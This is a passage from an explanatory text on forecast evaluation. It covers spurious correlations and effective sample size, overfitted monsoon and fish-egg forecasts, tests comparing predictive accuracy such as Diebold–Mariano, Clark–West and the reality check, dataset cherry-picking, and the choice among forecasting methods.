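Nearby places have similar weather, so many of these predictors nearly duplicate one another. DelSole estimated that April averages of seven atmospheric variables contain the equivalent of 505 independent series. If none of them were related to a region's summer rainfall, about 25 would still pass a 5 per cent significance test.

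Forecasters have more candidate predictors to search when they can also choose the season and region. Averaging a single index over any run of consecutive months in the preceding year gives 78 versions of it. Forecasters also commonly map the correlations between a predictor and the outcome, then average the predictor over the area where they are strongest, so the outcome determines the region.

Two unrelated series can be correlated just because both have trends, even if no one searched for a correlation. Suppose each rises steadily over the record by three times the standard deviation of its yearly fluctuations. The trend adds a variance of 3²/12 = 0.75 to a fluctuation variance of 1, so the correlation is about 0.75/1.75 = 0.43. In 50 years of data, that would look highly significant. Removing the trends first, or correlating the changes from one year to the next, avoids the problem.

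### Effective sample size

Because two autocorrelated series can easily rise and fall together by chance, a 50-year record can contain much less information than 50 independent years. The effective sample size is the number of independent pairs that would determine the correlation equally well:

effective n = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

In this formula, a and b are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* traces the formula to Bartlett in 1935. The formula applies to unrelated series in which a fixed fraction of each departure from the mean carries over to the next step, so the autocorrelations at lag k are aᵏ and bᵏ. The variance of the sample correlation is then about 1/n times the sum of (ab)ᵏ over all lags, counting each nonzero lag both forwards and backwards. That sum is (1 + ab)/(1 − ab), and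 dividing n by it gives the formula.

With n = 50 and a = b = 0.8, the effective sample size is 50 × 0.36/1.64, or about 11. The correlation needed for significance at the 5 per cent level rises from 0.28 to 0.60. An analyst who kept using 0.28 would find a significant correlation between two unrelated series about 40 per cent of the time.

This matters only if both series are autocorrelated. If b is zero, the effective sample size is n. The formula assumes that the series are stationary, so it doesn't correct for shared trends. It also doesn't correct for searching through many predictors.

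### The fish eggs at Scripps Pier

Choi, Saberski and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of making testable predictions*, describe a nearly perfect relation that failed its first real test. Since 2013, researchers had counted fish eggs in roughly weekly net samples from Scripps Pier in La Jolla, California. The samples contained eggs of up to 46 species. The team also had daily sea temperatures, but these correlated only weakly with the egg counts, whatever the delay between the two.

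They therefore looked for a link between each year's largest temperature rise within a window of about a month and its highest egg count from June to August. The last day of the window moved from 1 April to 18 June. Over the seven summers from 2013 to 2019, the correlation reached 0.98.

The relation passed some sensible checks. The correlation stayed above 0.95 for windows of three to five weeks, and it weakened when the team smoothed the daily temperatures, which suggested that the sudden rise mattered rather than the general warming of spring. The relation would also have passed an ordinary holdout test. Choi and colleagues remark that the fit was so close that almost any three or more of the years would have predicted the others well.

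Because they had only seven data points, they published a forecast of 801 eggs for 2020 before the summer peak. The forecast failed while the paper was still in peer review, because the actual peak was far lower.

A toxic algal bloom is a plausible explanation for the forecast's error. From early April to mid-May, the bloom reached nine times the highest concentration previously recorded there. The dark water absorbed more sunlight, which may have exaggerated the spring temperature rise, and the bloom killed many fish that might have spawned. Both effects would make the forecast too high, as it was.

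But Choi and colleagues also re-examined their definitions. The highest count of 2020 had come in spring, so they tried using the peak of the whole year and letting the temperature rise occur at any time before it. The relation broke down, and not only because of 2020. They then returned to the original seven years and moved the dates dividing spring from summer. Small shifts reduced the correlation substantially. Before publishing, they had varied the length of the window but not these dates.

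The relation may not have been entirely accidental. Seven pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values have a correlation of at least 0.98, positive or negative, only about once in 9,000 tries, and Choi and colleagues don't describe a search on that scale. However, a single extreme year can produce a high correlation much more easily. Even if part of the relation was real, a forecaster can't rely on it when it depends so heavily on the exact date when spring ends.

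A simpler relation at the same pier held up better. When the sea was colder on average from December to February, there were more eggs on average from March to August. Researchers had found this in five years of data, and it held for three more, including 2020, the year of the bloom, though three successes are only modest evidence. The relation also had a known explanation, because cold water there is a sign of upwelling, which brings nutrients to the surface. An average over half a year uses many egg samples and changes little if its first day moves by a week, whereas a yearly peak depends on one sample.

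### How often published links survive

A simple relation with a plausible mechanism can fail too. In 1998, US fishery managers began adjusting sardine catches based on the sea temperature at Scripps Pier. Zwolinski and Demer (2019) recount that a 2010 reanalysis no longer found a correlation between that temperature and sardine recruitment, the number of young fish joining the population. The managers dropped the rule, then adopted a new one in 2014 that used another correlation.

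Most published links between the environment and recruitment fail when researchers test them on new data. Myers (1998) reviewed 77 that had been retested and found that only 22 still held, according to *Durability of environment–recruitment relationships in aquatic ecosystems* (Tamburello, Connors and colleagues, 2019). If all 77 had been coincidences, about four would have passed a 5 per cent test on new data alone, so some of the links were probably real. The most durable links involved temperature at the edge of a species' range, where the temperatures a fish can tolerate matter more than complex interactions with other species.

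Tamburello and colleagues retested 23 links for nine species in the San Francisco estuary, using 9 to 40 additional years of data. Most links kept their direction and strength, but their predictive power declined. The main retest was lenient because it pooled the old data with the new. For several links, it also used only data from after an invasive clam entered the estuary in 1986 and depleted the food supply. Tamburello and colleagues warn that refitting a link after every such change makes it look durable but doesn't help a manager who can't know when the next change will come.

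Fishery managers make little use of environmental predictors of recruitment. *Can regime shifts in reproduction be explained by changing climate* cites a survey of the Northeast Atlantic in which none of 230 stock assessments and 11 of 102 short-term forecasts used them.

### The Indian monsoon regression

In the late 1980s, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) began forecasting the country's June–September rainfall with two new models. One counted the favourable predictors and gave a category, such as "normal" or "deficient". The other was a nonlinear regression that gave the amount of rain. *Parametric and power regression models* presents the original version of the pair, with 15 predictors from India and around the world. IMD soon used 16.

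Gadgil, Srinivasan and colleagues (2002), in *On forecasting the Indian summer monsoon*, point out that the regression was fitted to only 31 years of data. They cite a 1956 warning by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that such a model can fit the years used to build it well and still make large errors in others. Even in an ordinary linear regression, 16 useless predictors would explain on average 53 per cent (16/30) of the variance in those 31 years. If the predictors were normally distributed, the average squared error in new years would be more than twice that of always forecasting the mean.

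Early studies suggested that the model was larger than it needed to be. *A Parsimonious model for prediction of monsoon rainfall in India* (1991) found that five of the original 15 predictors were enough to assess the chance of normal rainfall in most cases. In 1995, another team proposed a linear regression with three predictors, which Gadgil and colleagues say performed as well as the model with 16.

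IMD's category forecasts were nevertheless correct every year from 1988 to 2001, but that record is less impressive than it seems. "Normal" meant within about 10 per cent of the average, which describes 70 per cent of all years since 1871. Every year from 1989 to 2001 was normal, so someone who always forecast "normal" would have been right in all 13.

The forecasts of the amount of rainfall were less impressive. IMD stated a model error of ±4 per cent, but the actual root mean squared error was 7.6 per cent. *Updated operational models for long-range forecasts of Indian summer monsoon rainfall* reports that IMD replaced four predictors after errors in 1996–99 were larger than expected. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, by the thirteenth normal year in a row, the regression's quantitative forecasts had failed for six consecutive years.

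For the 2002 monsoon season, IMD forecast rainfall at 101 per cent of average. July's rainfall was 49 per cent below average, the largest July deficit on record. The government later told India's Parliament that rainfall for the whole season was 19 per cent below average.

This failure doesn't prove that the model was overfitted. The three-predictor regression did even worse, forecasting 110 per cent. Physical models of the atmosphere and ocean that were started in May also missed the drought, although one started in June indicated large deficits in the north-west. The information needed for a correct forecast may not have existed in May. The stronger evidence against the 16-predictor model is its few years of data per predictor and its large errors before 2002.

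In 2003, IMD dropped ten of the 16 predictors because they correlated weakly with the monsoon. The head of its long-range forecasting division told Down To Earth that the discarded predictors had been adding noise (*IMD overhauls monsoon forecast system*). IMD introduced a regression with eight predictors and a second model that gave probabilities for five categories of rainfall, so that forecasts could include the risk of drought (IMD, 2003).

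The new models missed the next drought, a 13 per cent deficit in 2004. In *Monsoon prediction*, Gadgil, Rajeevan and Nanjundiah (2005) analysed the operational forecasts back to 1932 and found that their skill had not improved over seven decades, despite repeated changes of model. However, IMD correctly forecast a deficient monsoon in 2015. *Performance of the Operational and Experimental Long-Range Forecasts* describes this as the first such forecast IMD had issued.

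### Artificial skill from choosing predictors

Dropping predictors whose correlations have weakened and adding others whose correlations look strong is a form of screening. Timothy DelSole and Jagadish Shukla have studied how screening produces artificial skill, apparent skill that disappears on independent data. DelSole quotes Gilbert Walker, who explained in 1914, when he was head of the Indian weather service, how the chance of a high accidental correlation grows with the number of pairs examined.

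DelSole demonstrated the effect by building a monsoon model from sea temperatures. He mapped their correlation with monsoon rainfall, once for January to March and once for April to June. He calculated how closely each year's sea temperatures matched each map, which gave two time series. A regression on these series explained 74 per cent of the variance in rainfall from 1950 to 1989, and the model also appeared skilful under leave-one-out cross-validation. But on the withheld years from 1990 to 2006, the correlation between forecast and observed rainfall was −0.12.

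Cross-validation failed because DelSole had deliberately drawn the maps from all the data, including each year it later left out. The same procedure could make random data look useful. With the real sea temperatures, one map explained 39 per cent of the variance in rainfall. When he matched the rainfall with sea temperatures from randomly selected years, so that there could be no real relation between them, three maps explained 28, 31 and 32 per cent.

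DelSole then compared IMD's operational predictors with the best six of 200 series of random numbers. After allowing for screening, he concluded that the skill of some operational forecasts was consistent with no skill. He reports a correlation of −0.42 between the operational forecasts and rainfall for 1999 to 2007. With only nine years of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant, so this one does not show that the forecasts were worse than useless.

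Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Indian monsoon rainfall prediction in the context of recent global warming*, agree that the operational forecasts from 1989 to 2012 had little skill but give a different reason. They argue that recent warming changed what makes the monsoon predictable, and that the models missed new influences such as a type of El Niño centred further west in the Pacific. If they are right, the old predictors may have been genuine but later stopped working.

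DelSole's test on withheld years can't settle the disagreement, because those years fall in the same period of change. His random-data experiments are more informative because they show that screening alone can produce much of the apparent skill, even when the climate hasn't changed. They don't rule out a real change as well. Whether or not the climate changed, the original fit was a poor guide to later accuracy.

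DelSole and Shukla also corrected an error in their 2002 study of monsoon prediction. The average winter temperature in northern Europe had appeared to be the most useful predictor they examined. Their *Corrigendum* explains that they had used the winter after each monsoon instead of the one before it.

The problem has continued in forecasts of the monsoon's onset date. Bürger (2019), in *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction*, argues that IMD's reported correlation of 0.78 is probably too high, because the data used to define and verify the model overlapped. He calculates a correlation of only 0.24 for a newer method whose developers claimed it could predict the onset two weeks earlier than other methods. He considers a physical model the most reliable choice, although its correlation of about 0.7 is lower than the one IMD reported.

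### A large dataset with few independent days

In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) show that a model can overfit even with hundreds of thousands of observations. They used 618,650 daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh, covering 1948 to 2014, to forecast whether the next day would be wet. One model, a random forest, received only the station and date, so it had no information about recent weather.

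Alve and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen wet day a higher chance of rain than a randomly chosen dry day. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Forecast of next-day rain | AUC |
|---|---|
| Station and date only, random split | 0.889 |
| Station and date only, tested on later years | 0.835 |
| Climatology, tested on later years | 0.859 |
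| Best model with recent rainfall, tested on later years | 0.879 |

With a random split, the model without weather data scored higher than any model did when tested on later years, because its training data included other stations' records for the same days as the test data. When it rains at one station, it often rains at others too, so the model could learn which dates had been wet. This did not help it predict later years, where it did worse than climatology.

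Because rainfall is correlated between stations, the dataset also contains far fewer independent observations than rows. The median correlation of daily rainfall between two stations was 0.31. If every pair had that correlation, 35 stations would give an estimate of average rainfall on a given day only as precise as one from about three independent stations (35/(1 + 34 × 0.31)). Alve and colleagues allow for dependence in their confidence intervals by resampling whole years instead of single days.

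Models given recent rainfall as an input did show some real skill, with a Brier skill score of 0.074 against climatology (95 per cent interval 0.064 to 0.088). Removing the station and the year from the inputs raised the score to 0.091, which suggests that the models had been using them to fit chance patterns in the training years. Adding the latest observations from other stations raised it to 0.131. These observations were legitimate inputs because a forecaster would have them when making the forecast. The skill disappeared for forecasts more than two days ahead, and no model significantly beat climatology for monthly totals.

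### Warning signs and checks

Most of these failures had a visible warning sign, and a fairly easy check could have exposed each weakness before anyone relied on the forecasts.

| Case | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fish eggs | Seven data points, with each peak taken from one sample | Move the dates of the seasons and recalculate the correlation |
| 16-predictor monsoon regression | About two years of data per predictor | Compare its category forecasts with always forecasting "normal" |
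| Monsoon model from correlation maps | Predictors chosen from the same years as the test | Redraw the maps without the test years |
| European winter temperature | One predictor far more useful than expected | Compare the date of every input with the forecast origin |
| Bangladesh rainfall | A high score without any weather data | Test on later years and compare with climatology |

When a search has already taken place, the forecaster can measure how well it would have done by luck:

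1. List every predictor, region and season that was open to choice.
2. Shuffle the years of the outcome, so that any real relation disappears.
3. Repeat the entire search and record the best correlation.
4. Do this 1,000 times and count how often the best correlation is at least as high as the original one.

If that happens more than about 50 times, the original finding is weak. Shuffling suits the monsoon because its yearly rainfall has no significant autocorrelation, according to Gadgil and colleagues. If the outcome were autocorrelated, shuffling would make accidental correlations look rarer than they are, so the forecaster should instead replace the outcome with simulated series with the same autocorrelation.

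This test works only if the list is complete, and the fish-egg case shows how easily researchers can overlook a choice. Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the target before any evaluation. A forecaster who later changes a threshold, region or season should report the results under both definitions. They also recommend checking that small changes in a threshold have little effect on the measured accuracy. If a dry spell means less than 5 mm of rain in ten days, for example, a forecast shouldn't look excellent only because 5.1 mm fell.

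DelSole's limit of one predictor for every ten independent observations, which is close to Burnham and Anderson's rule, would have allowed three predictors for the 31-year monsoon record. The three-predictor model's forecast for 2002 shows that staying within this limit doesn't guarantee success.

A company that wants to keep its forecasts private can still register them before the outcome is known. Aitken and colleagues suggest publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

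Testing a model on data from other places can sometimes be faster than waiting for new years of data. *Bayesian hierarchical stock–recruitment models for setting conservation limits for Atlantic salmon stocks* describes a Scottish study that left out whole salmon stocks in cross-validation. The researchers rejected a flexible model of how stocks vary by location and kept a linear relation with latitude.

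Researchers have only one Pacific Ocean on which to test El Niño forecasts. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), which forecasts El Niño from a learned summary of conditions in the tropical Pacific, proposes adding earlier years, though their observations are sparser, or first training on simulations from climate models. Its developers considered blending models differently for each season only after seeing the results for the verification years. They did not test the blend because choosing it then would have tuned the method to those years.

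## Deciding whether one method is really more accurate

When two methods forecast the same months, one almost always has the lower error, even if they would be equally accurate in the long run. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) imagines two sets of inflation forecasts, one from a survey of forecasters (MSE 1.80) and one from bond prices (MSE 1.92). The survey's lower error may be due to chance. To judge whether it is, an analyst also needs to know how many forecasts there were and how much the difference in error varied from one forecast to the next.

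### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It starts from a loss for each forecast, such as its absolute or squared error, chosen to suit the forecast's use. For each period t, the analyst subtracts one method's loss from the other's:

d(t) = loss of A − loss of B

A month that is hard for both methods, such as a flood, raises both losses, so much of its effect cancels out. If the methods are equally accurate, the differences average zero in the long run. The test statistic is the mean difference, d̄, divided by its standard error:

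DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ω² measures how much the differences vary. For forecasts one step ahead, ω² is the variance of the differences.

Suppose that A's absolute error minus B's, in m³/s, was 2, −1, 3, 0, 4, 1, −2, 3, 2 and −1 over ten months. The mean is 1.1, so B was more accurate on average. The variance is 3.69, which gives

DM = 1.1 / √(3.69/10) = 1.81

With so few forecasts, the estimated variance tends to be too low. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore proposed multiplying the statistic by

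√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

They also use Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. In the example, the factor of √0.9 lowers the statistic to 1.72. This is below the 5 per cent critical value of 2.26, so the analyst can't rule out equal accuracy. Two equally accurate methods would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −0.35 to 2.55, so B could be slightly worse than A or much better.

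Diebold stresses that the test assumes only that the mean, variance and autocovariances of the differences stay constant over time. It doesn't require knowing the models, so it also works for forecasts from experts, markets or secret software. Both methods' losses may drift, as long as they drift together. Diebold recommends plotting the differences to look for trends and breaks. If B's whole advantage came after a new dam opened, the average of 1.1 would describe neither period. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) developed a version that remains reliable when the mean difference changes, but it still tests only the average over the whole period.

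### Longer horizons

Twelve-month forecasts made in successive months miss most of the same surprises, so their loss differences are usually autocorrelated. In the earlier random-walk example, 49 overlapping errors contained about as much information as 6.5 independent ones. If the loss differences were correlated in the same way, an analyst who treated them as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 2.7 and find a "significant" difference between equally accurate methods nearly half the time.

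For a horizon of h, the variance therefore has to include the covariances:

ω² = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + … + γ(h−1)]

where γ(j) is the covariance between differences j periods apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts made h or more periods apart have no future steps in common.

In short samples, these covariances are very unreliable. In the ten-month example, γ(1) is −1.72 and γ(2) is −0.63. If the same ten differences had come from two-step-ahead forecasts, ω² would drop from 3.69 to 0.25 and the corrected statistic would rise from 1.72 to 5.93. For three-step-ahead forecasts, ω² would be −1.02, and the analyst couldn't calculate the statistic.

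Negative variance estimates are common in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative estimate about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40 per cent of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, so that the difference in accuracy automatically counts as significant. In the worst simulated cases, this made a test at the 10 per cent level reject equal accuracy almost half the time when the methods were in fact equally accurate.

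For horizons beyond one step, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone. It estimates ω² from the slow fluctuations in the differences, so the estimate can't be negative, and it uses stricter critical values. On the ten differences, the test statistic is 2.91, just above the critical value of 2.78, which is much weaker evidence than 5.93. For one-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues prefer the ordinary corrected test because it detects real differences more often.

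### When one model contains the other

Analysts often compare a small model with a larger one that adds predictors. For example, they might add spring snowpack to a river model. The small model is nested in the larger one because the two are identical when the extra coefficients are zero.

Suppose snowpack has no effect on the river. Estimating a coefficient for it still adds noise to the forecasts, so the larger model will tend to have a higher MSE, even though the two models would be equally accurate if their true coefficients were known. In *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, Clark and West (2006) ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. A 10 per cent test on the ordinary difference in MSE typically favoured the larger model less than 1 per cent of the time. Because the test favours the larger model so rarely, it will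 also miss many predictors that do help.

Clark and West correct for the noise by subtracting the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. With 1 for the small model and 2 for the larger one, the adjusted difference is

f = e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

The analyst then tests whether the mean of f is greater than zero, using a one-sided 5 per cent critical value of 1.645. In the simulations, when the extra predictors were useless, this test typically favoured the larger model about 4 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent.

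The formula simplifies to f = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁). Its average is positive if the extra predictors tend to move the forecast in the direction of the small model's error. For example, if the small model's MSE is 100, the larger model's is 101 and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 4, the adjusted difference is 100 − (101 − 4) = 3. The snowpack may therefore contain useful information even though the model that includes it was slightly less accurate.

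Sometimes an analyst doesn't know whether two models are effectively the same. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, so the analyst doesn't have to test for this first.

### Which method will forecast better next time

A genuine predictor can still make forecasts worse, as the 10 per cent carry-over did in the earlier river example when the forecaster had only 60 months of data to estimate it. With enough test data, the Clark–West test would detect the carry-over, but someone issuing next month's forecast should still leave it out.

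Giacomini and White (2003) designed the test in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* for that forecaster. It compares complete forecasting methods, including how each one estimates its parameters and how many months of data it uses, so the estimation noise that Clark and West remove counts against the larger model. The theory requires a limited training window, such as the latest 60 months, because the noise would eventually disappear if the window kept growing.

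Giacomini and White also test whether anything known at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. A forecaster could regress the loss differences on soil moisture at each origin. If a neural network is more accurate after wet months and climatology after dry ones, their average losses may be equal, but the forecaster could still gain by switching between them.

Giacomini and White compared three ways of forecasting US economic data from 146 variables. For four price indexes, they could not distinguish any of the three from a simple autoregression. For four measures of real economic activity, a method that shrinks the coefficients appeared to be best.

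### Comparing many methods

Suppose 20 methods are all exactly as accurate as a benchmark, and their results are independent. If each is compared with the benchmark in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear significantly more accurate. The simplest remedy is to adjust the p-values. For six tests, Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on. It works however the tests are related, but it is too strict when the methods make similar errors.

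Corradi and Swanson (2012), in *A Survey of Recent Advances in Forecast Accuracy Comparison Testing*, count Halbert White's work from 2000 on comparing many models among the key contributions to the field. White's reality check tests whether the best of the methods really beats the benchmark:

1. Calculate each method's average advantage over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial record by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random, with replacement. Use the same blocks for every method.
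3. Calculate each method's average advantage in the artificial record, subtract its original average advantage, and note the largest result. The subtraction makes every method equal to the benchmark apart from luck.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima at least as large as the original one.

Drawing blocks preserves the autocorrelation, and using the same blocks for every method preserves the similarity between methods. The best of 20 independent methods needs an advantage of about 2.8 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.645 for a single method. If the methods' results have a correlation of 0.9, about 2.2 standard errors are enough.

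Adding very inaccurate methods to the reality check can keep it from detecting a good one. Step 3 treats even a very inaccurate method as if it were equal to the benchmark, so an erratic one can produce large maxima by chance. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each method's advantage by its standard error and does not treat clearly inferior methods as equal to the benchmark. With 60 months of data, a method is clearly inferior if it falls more than about 1.7 standard errors below the benchmark.

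The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011, compares methods without a benchmark. The analyst tests whether all the methods are equally accurate, removes the worst if they are not, and repeats this with the rest until the test no longer detects a difference. With a 5 per cent test and enough data, the remaining set contains the best method at least 95 per cent of the time. If 15 of 20 methods remain, the data contain too little information to choose among them. A poor method can also remain because its losses vary too much for the test to reject it.

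These procedures correct only for the methods the analyst includes. If someone tried 50 versions of a network and entered only the best one, the p-value will be too low.

### Statistical power and the Nordic comparison

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80 per cent. In the ten-month river example, this effect is about 2.0 m³/s, nearly twice the observed difference. If the differences kept varying by the same amount, the analyst would need about 29 months of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.1 m³/s.

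Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, calculated the minimum detectable effect before making any forecasts with the models under test. The study forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, over the next 96 hours in nine Nordic zones. It compares three foundation models (Chronos-2 and two sizes of Mistral AI's Timestral) with two baselines, a seasonal ARIMA model and a gradient-boosting model. Nicolaysen also registered the design and analysis code in advance, so they could not be adjusted to suit the results.

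The main test used 2025 data, which might have been in the foundation models' training data. A second test used only data from the two weeks after Timestral's release on 15 October 2026.

| | 2025 | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Daily forecast origins | 361 | 14 |
| MAPE of the foundation models | 6.2–6.4% | 8.0–8.5% |
| MAPE of the two baselines | 7.3% and 7.6% | 9.2% and 9.3% |
| Foundation models' advantage (percentage points) | 0.95–1.35 | 0.73–1.33 |
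| Minimum detectable effect (percentage points) | 0.41 | 2.99 |

On the 2025 data, all six comparisons between a foundation model and a baseline had p-values below 0.0001. The advantages were similar after the release, but Nicolaysen reported all six as "not determined" because they were smaller than the minimum detectable effect.

That effect comes from a short formula:

(t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × √(ω²/n) / c

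Here c is the small-sample factor of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, with h = 4 because daily four-day forecasts overlap. The first t-value is the threshold for significance. A true difference exactly at that threshold would be significant only about half the time, so the second t-value raises the chance to 80 per cent. With ω² = 7.65 and n = 14, the formula gives

(2.16 + 0.87) × √(7.65/14) / 0.749 = 2.99

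If the true advantage was 1.3 points, a test with 14 origins had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. About 70 daily origins would have lowered the minimum detectable effect to 1 point. Nicolaysen could not make up for having so few origins by counting each zone separately, because neighbouring zones share weather and trade electricity. The study therefore averages the nine zones into one loss for each origin.

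Four of the six comparisons after the release still had p-values below 0.05 after Holm's correction. Nicolaysen had decided in advance to ignore significance whenever the difference was below the minimum detectable effect. This is stricter than usual, because under the study's assumptions a difference of about 2.1 points would already have been significant.

The strict rule was sensible here, because the small p-values are suspect. Timestral's larger version beat gradient boosting by 1.22 points with a test statistic of 17.97, which implies a standard error of about 0.07. The variation in the same comparison in 2025 suggests a standard error of about 0.76 for 14 origins. The variance estimate probably came out far too small, as it did when the ten river differences were treated as two-step forecasts.

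The figure of 2.99 has a weakness too, because Nicolaysen estimated ω² from the differences between the two baselines. The foundation models' differences from the baselines varied less in 2025, and using these differences would have given minimum detectable effects of about 1.9 to 2.5 points, still larger than any advantage after the release.

"Not determined" doesn't mean the methods are equally accurate. The advantages are similar in both periods, so there is no sign that leakage explains the 2025 result, but two weeks of data are too little to rule it out.

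### Choosing datasets that flatter a method

Researchers can also make a method look good by choosing which datasets to test it on. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on a collection of standard datasets. They then looked for the small selections of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

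Many published studies use about four datasets. With four datasets chosen to favour a particular method, 46 per cent of the methods could come first and 77 per cent could reach the top three. With three datasets chosen this way, more than half could come first and 92 per cent could reach the top three. With six, 77 per cent could still reach the top three.

Informer, the neural network that did worse than a seasonal ARIMA model in an earlier re-test, could rank first on a selection of up to five datasets. Its rank on individual datasets ranged from first to last. Exponential smoothing's rank varied much less, and it tied for the best median rank with NHITS, a newer neural network.

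The 46 per cent figure describes what a determined researcher could achieve, not how often an honest choice misleads. The collection offers more than 700 possible selections of four datasets, and a method has to look best on only one of them. But readers usually can't tell how researchers chose a study's datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how badly selective choice can mislead in a related task, classifying time series. The method it presents only discards the first quarter of every series, yet it beats the baseline on all 20 datasets chosen to favour it.

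Researchers can guard against this problem by fixing the list of datasets before seeing any results and reporting results on all of them. Significance tests on each dataset don't solve it, because a method may really be better on the four chosen datasets and worse on the rest.

An analyst with many datasets can also check whether the ranking depends on which ones are included. Shchur and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 100 in their benchmark and repeated this 1,000 times. On their score for probability forecasts, Chronos-2 stayed ahead of every other model, but either TiRex or TimesFM 2.5 could have come second on a slightly different set of tasks. Judging by the overall scores, Chronos-2's error was about 8 per cent lower than TiRex's, and TiRex's was less than 1 per cent lower than that of TimesFM 2.5.

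### Statistical and practical significance

With enough forecasts, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so a low p-value doesn't show that a method is worth adopting. In the Nordic study, the average advantage also hides large differences between zones. In the southernmost Swedish zone, the larger Timestral model had a MAPE of 15.4 per cent in 2025, compared with 20.2 per cent for the seasonal ARIMA model. In the Norwegian zone around Bergen, the figures were 0.59 and 0.72 per cent, a difference that is unlikely to matter in practice.

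Even the Swedish improvement may not be useful for every purpose. People forecast carbon intensity partly to shift tasks such as car charging to cleaner hours. If both forecasts lead to charging in the same hours, the more accurate one doesn't reduce emissions any further. To measure the benefit, an analyst would have to schedule the charging with each forecast and compare the actual emissions.

It helps to decide on the smallest worthwhile improvement before the test and then compare it with the confidence interval. Suppose a water manager would switch from A to B for a reduction in MAE of at least 1 m³/s. An interval from 0.2 to 0.6 would mean B is better but not by enough, and one from 1.3 to 2.1 would justify the switch. The actual interval, from −0.35 to 2.55, includes values both below and above 1, so the manager needs more months of forecasts if switching is expensive. If A and B cost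 the same and neither is in use yet, it makes sense to start with B, which has the lower error so far, without waiting for a significant result.

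## Choosing a method or combining several

With a benchmark, a way to split the data and an error measure in place, a forecaster can choose a method in five steps:

1. List a few candidates that suit the length of the series, its seasonality and the inputs available at the forecast origin.
2. Compare them with the benchmark by rolling origin, at the horizon that matters to the user.
3. Weigh differences in accuracy against cost, stability and ease of explanation.
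4. If several candidates are about equally accurate, keep the simplest.
5. After adopting a method, keep checking its errors.

Most candidates belong to one of five families.

**Exponential smoothing** keeps a running estimate of the level, ℓ, and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

ℓ(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)ℓ(t−1)

In simple exponential smoothing, the forecast is the latest level. With a smoothing parameter α of 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the weights keep shrinking by 30% with each step back. Fuller versions, called ETS (error, trend, seasonality) in software, also update a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way.

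**ARIMA** predicts each value from the values and errors just before it, often after differencing. With one lag of each, and z for the differenced series, the model is

z(t) = c + φz(t−1) + θε(t−1) + ε(t)

Seasonal versions add lags of a whole year.

**Regression with inputs** relates the outcome to other measurements, such as summer flow to spring snowpack. It works well when a known driver is available at the forecast origin, and its coefficients are easy to explain to a water manager.

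**Models trained across many series**, also called global models, use one set of parameters for all of them. A neural network or a set of decision trees might learn from 500 gauges at once, so patterns in the other gauges can improve forecasts for a gauge with three years of data.

**Foundation models** come pretrained, usually on both real and artificial series. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, is typical. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how the model splits the history into patches of 32 time points, passes them through a 20-layer transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), and predicts nine quantiles for each future step. The model has about 330 million parameters.

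### Matching the candidates to the series

A method can fail on the kind of data it was designed for if the series is too short. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series of 24 to 200 values from nine known processes, including a seasonal ETS model, and forecast the next 12 steps. On the seasonal ETS series with 24 monthly values, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast, which has no parameters to estimate. The software did not choose a seasonal model for any of these series because two yearly cycles were too few.

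With four or more cycles, the established methods caught up. On series from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA's MASE was then 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's.

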